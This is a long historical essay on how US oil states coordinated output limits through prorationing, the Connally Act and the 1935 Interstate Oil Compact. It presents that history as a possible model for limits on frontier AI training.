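# The Interstate Oil Compact of 1935: how states coordinated output limits, and what it offers as a model for limiting AI training

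## Why oil states limited output, and why one state could not do it alone

The Interstate Oil Compact is a formal agreement that six American oil states joined in 1935 to prevent the waste of oil. Congress consented to it, as it must for some kinds of agreement between states to take effect. The compact's text disclaimed price fixing and gave no state a quota. Yet for almost four decades the main producing states kept their output close to what buyers wanted. They relied on their own production orders, monthly federal forecasts of demand and a federal ban on shipping oil produced in violation of state law. In Texas, the largest producer, the system lasted from the 1930s until 1972, according to Phenomenal World (2020), which proposed reviving it after the 2020 price crash.

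This history is relevant beyond oil because the states were rivals. Governments that want to limit frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable AI models, face a similar difficulty, since each may gain by continuing while the others hold back.

### The rule of capture

The problem began with the rule of capture, a doctrine of property law under which oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it drained from under a neighbour's land. American courts based the rule on old cases about wild game and underground water, at a time when engineers knew little about reservoirs. Oil and gas lie under pressure in porous rock. A well lowers the pressure around it, so oil moves towards it from all sides, including from under neighbouring land. A landowner losing oil this way could get neither an injunction nor damages, so the only defence was to drill too.

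Suppose Adams and Baker each own half the land above a pool of a million barrels, oil sells for $1 a barrel, and a well costs $20,000 (the numbers are invented). If each drills one well and pumps slowly, the pressure lasts and they recover 200,000 barrels each. If each drills two wells and pumps as fast as possible, the pressure fails early and they recover only 120,000 each. If Adams drills two wells and pumps fast while Baker drills one and pumps slowly, they recover 300,000 barrels in total, and Adams gets 240,000 of them.

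If Baker waits, Adams makes $200,000 by racing and $180,000 by waiting. If Baker races, Adams makes $80,000 by racing and $40,000 by waiting. Adams therefore makes more by racing whatever Baker does, and the same is true for Baker. So both race, and each makes $100,000 less than if both had waited.

The losses were large, though nobody knew their exact size. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites federal estimates from the 1920s that racing recovered 20 to 25 percent of the oil in a pool and that controlled pumping could recover 85 to 90 percent. The estimate for controlled pumping looks optimistic. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) reports a 1957 industry estimate of 44 percent recovery even for fields under a single operator. The waste of capital is easier to document. On the Hendrick field in West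 Texas, companies drilled one well for every ten acres, at $57,000 a well, when one for every eighty acres would have drained the pool quickly.

Lease terms and the high cost of drilling also kept the race going. Most operators leased their land, and the lease usually obliged them to drill wells along the boundary to stop neighboring wells from draining the oil. A company that preferred to wait could lose its lease or owe damages. Most of the cost of oil went into finding it and drilling for it. In the early 1930s the average barrel cost about 81 cents to produce, of which only 21 cents went to operating the well. Once a well was drilled, its owner therefore had reason to keep pumping at almost any price. Some pumped more as the price fell, to keep up their income.

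### Prorationing and the two kinds of waste

The most complete solution is unitization, in which all the owners above a pool hand production to one operator and share the proceeds. It requires them to agree on a final value for each tract, which they rarely managed to do. By 1947, only 12 of some 3,000 American fields were fully unitized. Under prorationing, which requires less of the owners, the state limits total oil output and divides it among fields and wells, and every operator stays in business.

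The allowable is the amount of oil that the state permits producers to pump in a given period. The regulator sets one for the whole state, one for each field, and one for each well. If a state's wells could produce two million barrels a day but buyers will take only 900,000, the regulator can set the state's allowable at 900,000 and divide it among the fields and wells. To estimate demand, it can ask buyers for nominations, which are statements of how much oil they intend to buy in the coming month.

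Private companies sometimes limited output without the state. Libecap and Wiggins compared five large fields in Texas and Oklahoma and found that success depended on how few companies held the wells. On the Yates field six companies had wells at the start, and one of them owned 71 percent. They agreed on limits within two months and kept to them. On less concentrated fields the companies needed the state to enforce a limit. In East Texas, where 147 firms held wells or were drilling them within months of the discovery, even state orders failed without soldiers to enforce them. Five fields are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a company that holds most of a pool bears most of the damage from pumping too fast. It therefore has more reason to hold back than a company with a few acres, which draws largely on its neighbours' oil.

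Few people objected to a state limiting output to prevent physical waste, meaning oil or gas lost, burned or left unrecoverable underground. Limits to prevent economic waste were more contentious, because the term then included selling oil too cheaply, and a rule against that looked much like a rule to raise prices. In 1931 the Texas legislature let its regulator, the Railroad Commission, issue prorationing orders but forbade it to limit output to market demand, the amount that buyers would take at the going price. A federal court then struck down the Commission's orders because they were in fact based on market demand, although the Commission claimed they were meant to prevent physical waste. In 1932 the US Supreme Court upheld limits based on market demand in Oklahoma, and late that year the Texas legislature reversed its position and authorised them too.

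The two kinds of waste overlap. About 250,000 of the country's roughly 321,000 producing wells were "stripper" wells, which gave only about a barrel a day. When the price of oil fell below the cost of pumping such a well, its owner stopped, salt water could flood the sand, and the remaining oil was often lost for good. Owners abandoned some 22,000 stripper wells in 1931. This was a real argument for supporting the price, but also a convenient one for owners of expensive wells, who stood to lose their market to cheap oil. Motorists benefited from the glut. The average pre-tax price of gasoline across fifty cities fell from 20.92 cents a gallon in 1926 to 12.76 cents in 1933.

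### East Texas, 1930 to 1933

Soyster (1934), in *Review of the Petroleum Industry in the United States*, traced a pattern back to 1901 in which the discovery of a new field led to a rush of drilling, prices fell across the country, and the field then declined early. East Texas followed the same pattern on a larger scale.

On October 3, 1930, a prospector named C. M. Joiner struck oil in Rusk County, Texas. The field was 43 miles long and five miles wide, the largest then known, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. The land was in small parcels and a well cost only about $26,000, so thousands of small operators came in. By May 1931 the field was producing 315,000 barrels a day, and by July 528,000. The average price of a standard grade of Oklahoma and Kansas crude fell from 89 cents a barrel in January to 26 cents in July. One operator complained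 that he got ten cents a barrel, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

In April 1931 the Railroad Commission had ordered the field capped at 90,000 barrels a day, with the cap rising gradually to 130,000. Opponents got a court injunction against the order. In August output reached 738,035 barrels a day, and Governor Ross Sterling sent in the National Guard and closed the field for almost three weeks. It reopened under a limit of 225 barrels a day for each well. By November the Oklahoma and Kansas price was back to 73 cents.

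The recovery did not last. The Supreme Court upheld a ruling against Sterling's use of martial law. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, this left the Railroad Commission with 9,300 wells to police and no armed support. Most producers kept to their limits, but others produced "hot oil", meaning oil beyond what state law allowed, or won injunctions of their own. In late March 1933 the field's legal limit was 400,000 barrels a day, while estimates of actual output ranged from about 780,000 to a million. Output peaked in May at 1,074,180 barrels a day. By then the price of a leading grade of crude from the central states had fallen from 69 cents a barrel in January to 25 cents, and some East Texas oil sold for eight cents.

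### The problem between states

Better policing of output limits in Texas would have helped everyone, but Oklahoma could do much less by policing its own producers, because oil from all the states was sold in one market. At least 90 percent of American oil and oil products crossed a state or national border. Pipelines ran from Texas through Oklahoma and Kansas as far as New Jersey. A driver in Ohio might be burning gasoline from Texas, Oklahoma, Michigan or Pennsylvania.

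States therefore faced the same problem as the neighbouring landowners. Suppose two states supply the whole market, again with invented numbers. Each can limit its output to 400,000 barrels a day or let its producers pump 600,000. Oil sells for $1.00 a barrel if both states limit output, 75 cents if only one does, and 55 cents if neither does. The table gives the daily income of each state's producers.

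| | State B holds | State B opens up |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds** | A: $400,000; B: $400,000 | A: $300,000; B: $450,000 |
| **State A opens up** | A: $450,000; B: $300,000 | A: $330,000; B: $330,000 |

A's producers earn more if A opens up, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both states therefore open up, and the producers in each earn $330,000 a day, although they would have earned $400,000 if both states had held. Tax revenue follows the same pattern. With a five percent tax on the value of oil, each state collects $20,000 a day when both hold. A state that holds alone collects $15,000, while the other collects $22,500.

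State A could restore the price by cutting further. If B pumps 600,000 barrels and A cuts to 200,000, the total returns to 800,000 and the price to a dollar. A's producers then earn $200,000 a day and B's earn $600,000. Even the $300,000 that the table shows for a state that keeps its limit may be too high, since it assumes that A still sells all 400,000 barrels, and real buyers could switch to the cheaper field.

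In May 1933, after prices in Oklahoma fell to 25 cents a barrel, 26 operators in the Oklahoma City field pledged to keep the oil from their 218 wells off the market until they could sell it at a profit. East Texas kept setting production records. In the first half of that year, American output was 39 million barrels higher than a year earlier, even though the districts where production declined had a combined drop of 18 million barrels.

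Texas had somewhat more reason than a small state to limit its output, because it produced about 40 percent of the country's crude in 1932. If other states keep their output fixed, a state gains revenue from a little extra production only while its market share is smaller than the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. This elasticity was low for oil, because people with cars kept buying gasoline. But if other states replaced every barrel Texas withheld, the price would not change and Texas would only lose sales. Little prevented them from doing so in the early 1930s, when only Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas had prorationing laws and California's voters rejected one.

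To limit output together, states would need to agree on a total, divide it among themselves, detect when a state exceeded its share, and penalize it for doing so.

The target for total output has to cover the whole market. In the example, the target is 800,000 barrels a day, and limiting State A's output alone does not achieve it.

Dividing the total is harder, because every formula favours somebody. In East Texas, the Commission divided the field's total by wells, so operators drilled more wells to get a larger share, and the limit for each well had to fall from 225 barrels a day in September 1931 to 37 by December 1932. A congressional committee later blamed the field's rules for contributing to some 23,000 unnecessary wells. States were likely to quarrel over the shares of old and new fields. In 1932 a barrel cost 18 cents to produce in one Californian field and $2.13 in West Virginia,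 so dividing output by cost would have closed the old fields. Dividing it by past sales would have shut out the new ones.

To tell which producers exceed their share, a regulator needs measurements that the producers do not control. In 1931 the Texas Railroad Commission employed one engineer and no geologist, and some of its poorly paid field inspectors took bribes. Some operators moved hot oil, which was oil produced above the legal limit, through secret bypass pipes. Once it had mixed with legal oil in a tank or pipeline, nobody could tell the two apart.

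The expected penalty for overproducing has to exceed the gain. In the example, State B's producers make an extra $50,000 a day by raising output while State A keeps to its limit. If there is an even chance of catching them, the penalty must exceed $100,000 for each day of excess to deter them. Texas could not reliably impose such a penalty on oil leaving the state. The railroads held that they had to carry all oil offered for interstate shipment, legal or not, and obtained an injunction against state officials who interfered. Producers learned to address a shipment to a buyer in another state, then redirect it in transit to a buyer in Texas.

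## 1931 to 1935: From governors' meetings to federal quotas to a compact

By September 1931 the oil states had agreed on a total output and divided it among themselves. They had no way to stop producers from exceeding these limits, and within two years several governors were asking Washington to take over. The states formed the compact in 1935, after both the informal agreement and the federal takeover had run into trouble.

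### The Oil States Advisory Committee

The companies had tried first. In 1929 producers meeting in Houston proposed to hold that year's output to the 1928 level and asked the Federal Oil Conservation Board for approval. President Coolidge had created the board in 1924 to study oil problems, and its members were the Secretaries of War, the Navy, the Interior and Commerce. The Attorney General advised that the board had no power to approve such a deal, according to the Department of the Interior. Without official approval, the companies risked breaking antitrust law. Officers of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main association, threatened to go ahead anyway and let the courts decide, according to Time's *conservation roundabout*. The Hoover administration preferred that the states limit output together, which they might do lawfully because the Constitution lets states make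 agreements with one another if Congress consents.

The states took up the idea when prices collapsed. On February 28, 1931, the governors of Oklahoma and Texas met representatives of Kansas and New Mexico in Fort Worth and agreed to form the Oil States Advisory Committee, made up of governors' delegates. It first met on March 9, with seven states present, according to *Making A Difference* (2006), a history published by the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission (IOGCC), which the compact later created. In April the committee told the federal board that no state could solve the problem with its own laws, because new fields elsewhere could cancel out its cuts. It asked for a permanent agreement between the states, and for federal forecasts of demand to guide them until they had one.

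The committee described its purpose as conservation. When Robert Penn, the Texas member, was asked at a hearing in March 1931 why the committee had not discussed price, he answered, "Because our attorneys told us we could be concerned only with conservation." He added that the members did discuss prices as individuals. *Legal Planning of Petroleum Production*, a 1933 article by the lawyers Marshall and Meyers, reports the exchange. Marshall and Meyers thought the states were using the word "conservation" for several different aims.

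The forecasts came from a voluntary committee of economists attached to the federal board. It estimated that the country would need 461,434,000 barrels of crude from April to September 1931. It gave Texas 35.25 percent of this, Oklahoma 24.56 percent, California 20.94 percent and all other states 19.25 percent, but no state had to follow these figures.

On September 11, 1931, regulators from Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas met the Advisory Committee in Oklahoma City and agreed on shares close to the forecast. Texas was to produce 902,000 barrels a day, Oklahoma 546,000 and Kansas 110,000. (The IOGCC gives 900,000 for Texas, out of a national total of 2,376,000.) The three states signed a one-page agreement, and California, Wyoming, New Mexico and Colorado said they would go along. The Texas delegate promised only that his state's Railroad Commission would limit output as far as the law allowed.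 The Commission then set the state's allowable output at 880,000 barrels a day, slightly below the agreed figure.

Under the agreement, according to Marshall and Meyers, the states divided the forecast by "horse-trading". Each state's regulator also collected nominations from buyers, which in theory determined the demand for each field. Regulators often judged the nominations too high and adjusted them, nearly always downwards. The adjusted figures for a state's fields added up to roughly the share the state had accepted from the committee. A state could therefore follow an interstate quota while its formal orders referred only to its own buyers.

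The timing of the price recovery does not support giving the Oklahoma City meeting most of the credit, though the IOGCC treats the meeting as a turning point and reports that prices then rose to 92 cents. In the price series that Marshall and Meyers print, a mid-continent grade rose from 18 cents in late July 1931 to 62 cents on August 22. Troops had closed the big fields in Oklahoma and East Texas by then, but the states did not agree on shares for another three weeks. The agreement may have helped prices keep rising, to $1.04 in October 1932. It could not hold prices at that level once producers in East Texas and Oklahoma City were evading their limits on a large scale, and by January 20, 1933 the price had fallen to 44 cents.

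### The case for a permanent agreement

Northcutt Ely, who chaired the federal board's technical and advisory committee, argued for a more durable arrangement in a 1933 book, *Oil Conservation through Interstate Agreement*. Ely traced the trouble to the rule of capture, which made the amount of oil reaching the market depend on the number of wells rather than on demand. Unlike the owner of a coal or copper deposit, the owner of an oil lease could not wait for better times. Ely blamed the courts for this and thought legislatures could correct it.

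Ely thought legislation had to come from the states because they held the police power, the general power to regulate for the public good. In a later paper, *Future of State and Federal Oil Regulation*, he concluded that states should regulate their own fields and cooperate through an interstate advisory commission. His argument depends on a narrow reading of federal power. If Congress could regulate oil wells directly, the only reasons for a compact would be preference and speed.

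Ely's 1933 plan included an Interstate Oil Conservation Board that would estimate national demand assuming "reasonable prices". The Advisory Committee drafted its own plan, in which an agency would forecast demand, allocate quotas and recommend uniform state laws. Each state would tacitly agree to keep to its quota, and the federal government would hold imports to a quota too. A companion bill let a state cut output until the price at least equalled the average cost of production from old, settled wells.

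Marshall and Meyers objected that "average cost" could mean only the cost of pumping or also include a return on the investment. The difference was large, because operating the well made up only about a quarter of the full cost of an average barrel.

Marshall and Meyers also made a more basic objection, which applies to every later version of the system. They argued that demand exists only at a price. The system's supporters said that limiting output to market demand was neutral, because motorists bought much the same amount of gasoline whatever it cost. Marshall and Meyers replied that even if gasoline sales barely change, cheap crude attracts other buyers. Speculators store it, households burn it in furnaces, wasteful refiners can afford to use it, and exporters can undersell foreign fields. Whether a forecast of demand includes these buyers depends on the price the forecaster has in mind,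 so a regulator who holds output to the forecast helps bring about that price. The objection does not show that the limits were bad policy, but it does show that a state could not adopt them without affecting the price.

The draft compact came close to adoption, but a delay ended its chances. The Advisory Committee approved a bill in March 1932, the American Petroleum Institute endorsed it, and committees in both houses of Congress reported it with amendments. Its supporters then put off a vote until after the presidential election because they worried about a tariff on imported oil. In November the Institute voted to withdraw its money, another industry association refused to send delegates, and three of the states had elected new governors whose views nobody knew. The IOGCC reports that the industry groups had heard "a better plan was in the making". The Advisory Committee met in Fort Worth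 that month and disbanded.

### Federal quotas under the petroleum code

By the spring of 1933, East Texas oil was flooding the market again. In May the governors of Oklahoma and Kansas asked President Roosevelt for an act of Congress that would balance supply with demand and divide the demand among the states and among the fields within each state. Kentucky's governor wanted the Secretary of the Interior to have "dictatorial powers over the oil industry". Governor Miriam Ferguson of Texas wrote that illegal output in her state perhaps equalled legal output, and that her Railroad Commission was to blame for much of the excess. She saw some merit in a compact but thought it would bring years of litigation first. California's governor said producers there had a voluntary plan to cut output, but a group with no more than 5 percent of the state's production refused to join.

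Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, and on August 19 Roosevelt used it to approve a code of fair competition for the oil industry. Under the code, a federal agency estimated the demand for crude and allotted it among the states. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, administered the code, and the US Bureau of Mines calculated the figures, beginning with those for October and November. Edward Swanson, the Bureau's chief petroleum economist, supervised the work.

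To estimate gasoline demand, the Bureau predicted how many vehicles would be on the road in a given month and multiplied that number by average gasoline use per vehicle. In late 1933 there were about 7 percent fewer vehicles than a year earlier, but each used slightly over 7 percent more fuel. For December the Bureau estimated national demand at 28,242,000 barrels of gasoline. It then worked out how much Texas crude this required.

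| Texas, December 1933 | Barrels |
|---|---:|
| Gasoline used in Texas (5.1 percent of the national total) | 1,440,000 |
| Plus gasoline exports and additions to stocks | 598,000 |
| Minus motor fuel from miscellaneous sources | 113,000 |
| Plus Texas gasoline for the East Coast and the Indiana-Illinois district | 5,702,000 |
| Minus gasoline recovered from natural gas and blended in | 431,000 |
| **Gasoline that Texas refineries must make from crude** | **7,196,000** |
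| Crude needed, at 44 barrels of gasoline per 100 of crude | 16,355,000 |
| Minus foreign crude | 61,000 |
| Plus Texas crude for refineries in other districts | 12,966,000 |
| Plus Texas crude exported or burned directly as fuel | 801,000 |
| Minus crude arriving from other states | 2,533,000 |
| **Crude that Texas must produce** | **27,528,000** |

This averaged 888,000 barrels a day over 31 days, close to the share Texas had accepted in Oklahoma City two years earlier.

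The method replaced bargaining with calculation, but the Bureau still had to choose the percentages. It took them from the trade of 1932 and 1933. It assumed, for example, that Texas would supply 84.57 percent of the domestic crude that East Coast refineries used. One percentage point more would have given Texas about 3,600 more barrels a day and taken the same amount from other states. Swanson personally made these estimates of trade between regions. Relying on past trade favoured states that already had customers over states with newly discovered fields.

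Swanson expected the forecast for October and November to miss actual demand by no more than a quarter of one percent. That accuracy would be impressive for a national total, but it would not show whether the total was divided fairly among the states, or what demand would have been at a lower price.

Producers complied better under the federal system than under the informal one. In March 1933 the East Texas field produced roughly double its limit or more. By September 1934 it was over the limit by about 53,600 barrels a day, or about 12 percent, according to the Railroad Commission's own audit. A congressional subcommittee reported in January 1935 that national production was fairly close to the federal estimate of demand, and that the Federal Tender Board, which cleared shipments of East Texas oil, was getting much of the credit. The report is reprinted in the House Committee on Interstate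 and Foreign Commerce's *Petroleum Investigation* (1939).

State officials still disliked the arrangement. The committee that ran the code consisted mostly of industry leaders, with a few federal members and nobody from the states. Warwick Downing of Colorado, who had served on the Advisory Committee, argued that proration orders should take effect only if a majority of the oil states agreed to them.

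### The hot oil ban and the Connally Act

Federal enforcement rested largely on section 9(c) of the Recovery Act, which authorised the President to ban interstate shipments of hot oil. In January 1935, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Supreme Court struck the section down. The section let the President decide whether to impose a ban but gave no policy or standard to guide the decision, and the Court held that Congress could not hand over its power in this way. The rest of the code remained in force until May, when the Court invalidated the industrial codes generally.

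Congress quickly closed the gap with the Connally Act, which became law on February 22, 1935. The act banned the shipments directly, leaving the President no discretion. It defined "contraband oil" as oil produced, transported or taken from storage beyond the amounts that state law permitted. Offenders faced a fine of up to $2,000, six months in prison, or both, and could forfeit the oil. Forfeiture mattered more than the fine. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce thought it would be foolish to fine a shipper a trivial sum and then return a valuable cargo.

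Railroads claimed that they had to carry whatever oil a shipper offered. The Act therefore also let the President require a certificate of clearance for oil leaving a particular area, and a railroad that refused oil without one was not liable for damages. To protect consumers, the President could suspend the ban if the supply moving between states fell short of demand.

The Act enforced whatever limit each state had chosen. If Texas set its allowable at 900,000 barrels a day, federal officers could stop the excess from crossing the border, but if Texas raised the allowable to 1,200,000, they had to let the additional oil through. If a state set no limits, the officers had no grounds to stop any of its oil. The Act therefore solved much of a state's problem with its own producers, who could no longer evade its limits by shipping oil out of state. It did not put pressure on a state that wanted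 to produce more than its neighbours would like.

### From Ponca City to Dallas

Negotiations for a compact had resumed before the Court ruled. E. W. Marland, an oilman who had just won the governorship of Oklahoma, invited officials from the other oil states to meet at his home in Ponca City on December 3, 1934. Governor Alf Landon of Kansas, Governor-elect James Allred of Texas, and representatives of five other states attended, along with four members of the congressional subcommittee. Most of those present opposed federal control.

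In its January report, the subcommittee urged the states to adopt a compact, preferably one that gave the President or a federal agency some veto power. It wanted to let the governors try first, but noted that Congress would have ample time to legislate if they failed. By early February the legislatures of California, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas had authorised their governors to negotiate, and the delegates met at the Adolphus Hotel in Dallas on February 15.

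Marland and Allred disagreed about price. Blakely Murphy, a legal committee member whose account the IOGCC quotes, wrote that Marland believed in preventing economic waste, which to him meant that government should prorate output to obtain a fair price for crude. Murphy does not explain how this would work. But to meet a price target, several states would need a body that could set their total output and divide it among them, as the 1932 draft would have done. Otherwise each state could benefit from the higher price while leaving the others to cut output.

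The Texans would not accept anything that resembled price fixing. They expected price control to end in federal control, and Murphy called them "almost hysterical" on the subject. Their legislature had also set conditions in a resolution, and Allred, in *Legislative Messages of Hon. James V. Allred, Governor of Texas 1935-1939*, assured it that the compact would meet them by preventing waste "without price fixing, the creation or perpetuation of monopoly or regimentation". Texas probably also resisted because it was by far the largest producer. A quota board would have had more power over Texas than over any other state, and the smaller states would have had an interest in using that power. In 1931 Texas had accepted a figure from the other states, but its own Commission had issued the order.

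Downing, who had been working for a compact since 1931, wrote the compromise. It limited the compact's purpose to preventing physical waste. It dropped Marland's goal of preventing economic waste, along with the earlier draft's forecasting agency, quotas and federal promise on imports. The new commission could recommend measures to the states but could not impose them. The federal government did not get the veto that the subcommittee had wanted.

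Downing told the delegates that they agreed on essentials and differed only over "by what name we shall call the rose". He reminded them that they all wanted to protect the stripper wells. Closing such a well often meant losing its remaining oil, so a state could cut output to support the price and say, with some justification, that it was preventing physical waste. Marland gave up the power to make other states cut, but Oklahoma and Texas kept most of the legal grounds for deciding to cut their own output.

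The delegates adopted the compromise unanimously. Marland and Allred signed on February 16, along with representatives of California and New Mexico. Delegates from Arkansas, Colorado, Illinois, Kansas and Michigan recommended it to their governments. Allred asked the Texas legislature to be the first to ratify, pointing out that Congress was considering its own oil bills and would take notice of what the states did.

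Ickes was not persuaded. In a speech to the American Petroleum Institute the previous November, also in Dallas, he had raised the idea of making the oil industry a public utility. He later questioned in print whether interstate agreements on oil would be effective, while Landon enthusiastically defended them. Ickes was hardly neutral, since he had run the system that the compact was meant to replace. But he had reason for doubt, because a state that broke the compact would owe the others nothing.

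Roosevelt sent the agreement to Congress on August 9, 1935, with his *Message to Congress on the State Compact to Conserve Oil and Gas*, and Congress consented on August 27. Six states had ratified it by then: Colorado, Illinois, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas. California, which had produced a quarter of the country's oil in 1930, had signed the agreement in Dallas but had not ratified it.

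## What the 1935 compact bound the states to do

The compact has eight short articles, which the U.S. Congress (1935) printed in full when it consented to them on August 27, 1935. Articles III and IV required the states to pass laws. Article VI created the Interstate Oil Compact Commission (the Compact Commission) and let it give advice. The other articles covered the compact's purpose, its limits, and the terms for joining and leaving. No article limited how much oil a state could produce.

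### Laws against waste

Article II gave the compact a single purpose, which was to conserve oil and gas by preventing physical waste. Under Article III, each state agreed to pass laws against six practices, or to keep such laws in force if it already had them:

- operating an oil well with an inefficient gas-oil ratio, which means releasing too much gas for each barrel of oil;
- letting water drown a layer of rock that could still produce oil or gas in paying quantities;
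- letting gas escape needlessly from a natural-gas well, or burning it wastefully;
- creating unnecessary fire hazards;
- drilling, equipping, locating, spacing or operating wells in a way that wastes oil or gas or reduces the amount eventually recovered;
- making inefficient, excessive or improper use of reservoir energy, the pressure of gas and water that drives oil towards a well.

These are mostly engineering matters. Gas dissolved in oil helps push the oil to the surface, so a well that releases gas too quickly leaves oil underground. Spacing rules addressed the rule of capture more directly, because they could stop neighbours from crowding wells along a boundary.

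The duties were loose. A state had to legislate "within a reasonable time" and prevent the waste "within reasonable limits". The compact did not define an inefficient gas-oil ratio or an excessive use of reservoir energy, and it named nobody to decide whether a state's laws were good enough. One state could allow twice as much gas per barrel as its neighbour, and both could claim to have complied.

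The duty to protect reservoir energy could require a state to limit output, but only to the level that avoided damage to the reservoir. Suppose a field can produce 100,000 barrels a day without such damage, while buyers want only 60,000. A state that caps the field at 100,000 has met its duty under Article III. If it cuts the field to 60,000, it does so under its own law. Article III allowed such cuts, because its last sentence provided that the list of six practices "shall not limit the scope of the authority of any State". Texas and Oklahoma could therefore go on limiting output to market demand, and states without such limits did not have to adopt them.

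Representative Hale Boggs of Louisiana, a supporter of the compact, credited it with saving more than 15 billion barrels of oil, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Interstate Compact on Oil and Gas* (1967). He did not explain the figure. Even if it is right, much of the saving may have come from laws that states would have had anyway. Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas were limiting output before the compact existed. Louisiana, which did not join until 1941, had a law for regulating output by 1937, according to a report reprinted by the committee.

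### Keeping illegal oil out of commerce

Under Article IV, each state agreed to pass a law denying "access to commerce" to oil produced in violation of its valid conservation rules. It also agreed to set stringent penalties for wasting oil or gas. The delegates signed the compact when no federal ban on hot oil was in force, six days before the Connally Act became law.

The compact required each state to act only against oil that broke that state's own rules. If a Texas producer sent hot oil to a refinery in Kansas, Texas had to have a law against the shipment, but Kansas had not promised to turn it away. Texas still had the problem of stopping oil that had crossed its border or was about to. As with the Connally Act, a state that set no limits had nothing to enforce, because none of its oil counted as excess.

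The Connally Act provided the means of enforcement that Article IV lacked. The Compact Commission had no power to inspect wells or bring cases. The Act imposed fines and forfeiture, and it let the President require reports, maps and affidavits from the industry and provide for the inspection of companies' books and properties (Senate Committee on Finance, *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce*, 1937). By the end of 1936, the federal government had brought 222 criminal and 26 civil cases directly or indirectly involving the Act.

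### The disclaimer of price fixing

In Article V, which helped to secure Texas's signature, the states declared that the compact was not meant to authorise them to limit production to stabilise or fix the price. It was also not meant to create or perpetuate monopoly, or "to promote regimentation".

In the article, the states declared that the compact did not "authorize" them to limit output to support the price. They did not promise to give up any power they already had, and in 1932 the Supreme Court had upheld Oklahoma's limits based on market demand. On this reading, Oklahoma could keep its limits but could not use the compact to defend them. The article could also be read as a ban on limiting output to support the price, but the narrower reading fits the last sentence of Article III better.

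The disclaimer also limited what Congress had approved. If several states had agreed on a price and cut output together to reach it, they could not have argued that Congress's consent to the compact covered their agreement. From 1955, Congress required the Attorney General to report on whether the states' activities under the compact were consistent with Article V. In the 1967 report, which the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reprinted, Attorney General Ramsey Clark noted that the main oil states limited production independently of the compact.

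### A commission that could only recommend

Article VI gave each state one representative on the Compact Commission. Texas sends its governor, under the Texas Legislature's *Natural Resources Code*. The Commission had to study ways to prevent physical waste and report its findings to the states "for adoption or rejection". It could also "recommend the coordination" of the states' police powers to recover as much oil as possible in the long run.

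At the 1967 hearing, Representative Richard Ottinger of New York asked what the Commission did and whether it had ever required states to pass particular laws. Joseph Simmons of the Interior Department replied that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the states and could only make suggestions. It met twice a year. The states funded it through voluntary contributions, and Simmons said that if a state chose not to contribute, "that is their business".

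Simmons's main example was a study of state conservation rules. According to the IOGCC, it began in 1963, when Interior Secretary Stewart Udall asked for an analysis of how state regulation affected the industry. A committee of governors produced a 321-page report about a year later. The report identified weaknesses in the states' rules, but each legislature had to decide whether to correct them.

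The Commission may still have had considerable influence. Richard Leach, a political scientist at Duke University, wrote in 1957 that it had no legal power but was in practice the most powerful and respected agency in the oil and gas industry. The IOGCC quotes him in its own history. His claim is hard to test, because a state that followed a recommendation may have planned to do so anyway. The Commission's experts could probably help a state that wanted better conservation laws, but they had much less to offer one that wanted to produce more oil than its neighbours liked. By 1945 their work included drafting comprehensive statutes for states to use.

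### The double vote

Even a recommendation had to pass two votes. In the first, a majority of the states had to agree. In the second, votes were weighted by each state's average daily output over the previous calendar half-year, and the states in favour had to hold a majority of the weighted vote.

The table shows how the weighted vote would have looked with average output for the whole of 1936.

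| Member state | Output, thousand barrels a day | Share of weighted vote |
|---|---:|---:|
| Texas | 1,168 | 59.1% |
| Oklahoma | 564 | 28.5% |
| Kansas | 159 | 8.0% |
| New Mexico | 74 | 3.7% |
| Illinois | 12 | 0.6% |
| Colorado | very small | close to zero |

Texas could block any recommendation, even if the other five states all supported it. They would win the first vote five to one, but the proposal would still fail because they held only about 41 percent of the weighted vote.

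Texas needed three other states to win the first vote. Texas and Oklahoma together held almost 88 percent of the weighted vote but were only two of the six states. Texas could win with New Mexico, Illinois and Colorado, even if Oklahoma and Kansas objected. Those three small states, which together produced little more than 4 percent of the members' oil, could also block a proposal that Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas all supported, because the first vote would be tied at three to three.

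Texas had this veto only because other large producers stayed out. It would have lost the veto if new members had brought in more than about 360,000 barrels a day. California alone would probably have brought in more than that, since the federal forecast of 1931 had assigned it a fifth of national output. The country produced about 1.1 billion barrels in 1936, according to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, or about 3 million a day. If every producing state had joined, Texas would have held about 39 percent of the weighted vote.

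The formula tied a state's voting weight to its output, so a state that cut production lost influence. This mattered little because the Commission could only give advice. If the same votes had set quotas, a state could have gained influence over the next quota by exceeding the last one.

The wording also left it unclear what happened when a state missed a meeting. Article VI required a majority of "the whole number of the compacting States, represented at any meeting". If four of the six states attended, this could mean three votes (a majority of those present) or four (a majority of all members). It was unclear, too, whether Texas could block a proposal by staying away. The weights were shares of all the members' output, so the other five states would have had only 41 percent of the total weight but all the weight present.

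### Who joined, and for how long

Article I let the compact take effect once Congress had consented and any three of Texas, Oklahoma, California, Kansas and New Mexico had ratified. Oklahoma, Kansas and New Mexico, which together produced only about a quarter of the country's oil in 1936, could therefore have started it without Texas. Agreeing to cut output would have been risky for such a small group, because producers elsewhere could have taken the lost sales. It was much safer to agree to pass conservation laws, since a state could benefit from recovering more of its own oil whether or not others did the same.

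The six states that had ratified by August 1935 produced about two-thirds of the country's oil in 1936. California had signed in Dallas but did not ratify. Joining would have committed it to pass conservation laws, which may have been an obstacle because its voters had already rejected a prorationing law. In 1939 H. A. Breakey, an economist at the Bureau of Mines, told a House subcommittee that California still had no such law, and agreed with a member's suggestion that the industry there limited output "pretty well" on its own.

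Membership in the compact was a poor guide to which states were limiting output. Illinois ratified the compact but did not adopt prorationing. This was not clearly a breach, because Article III required laws against waste rather than limits based on market demand. It also made little practical difference in 1936, when Illinois produced only 12,000 barrels a day, but the state's output soon grew enormously. Louisiana had a law for limiting output in 1937 but was not a member.

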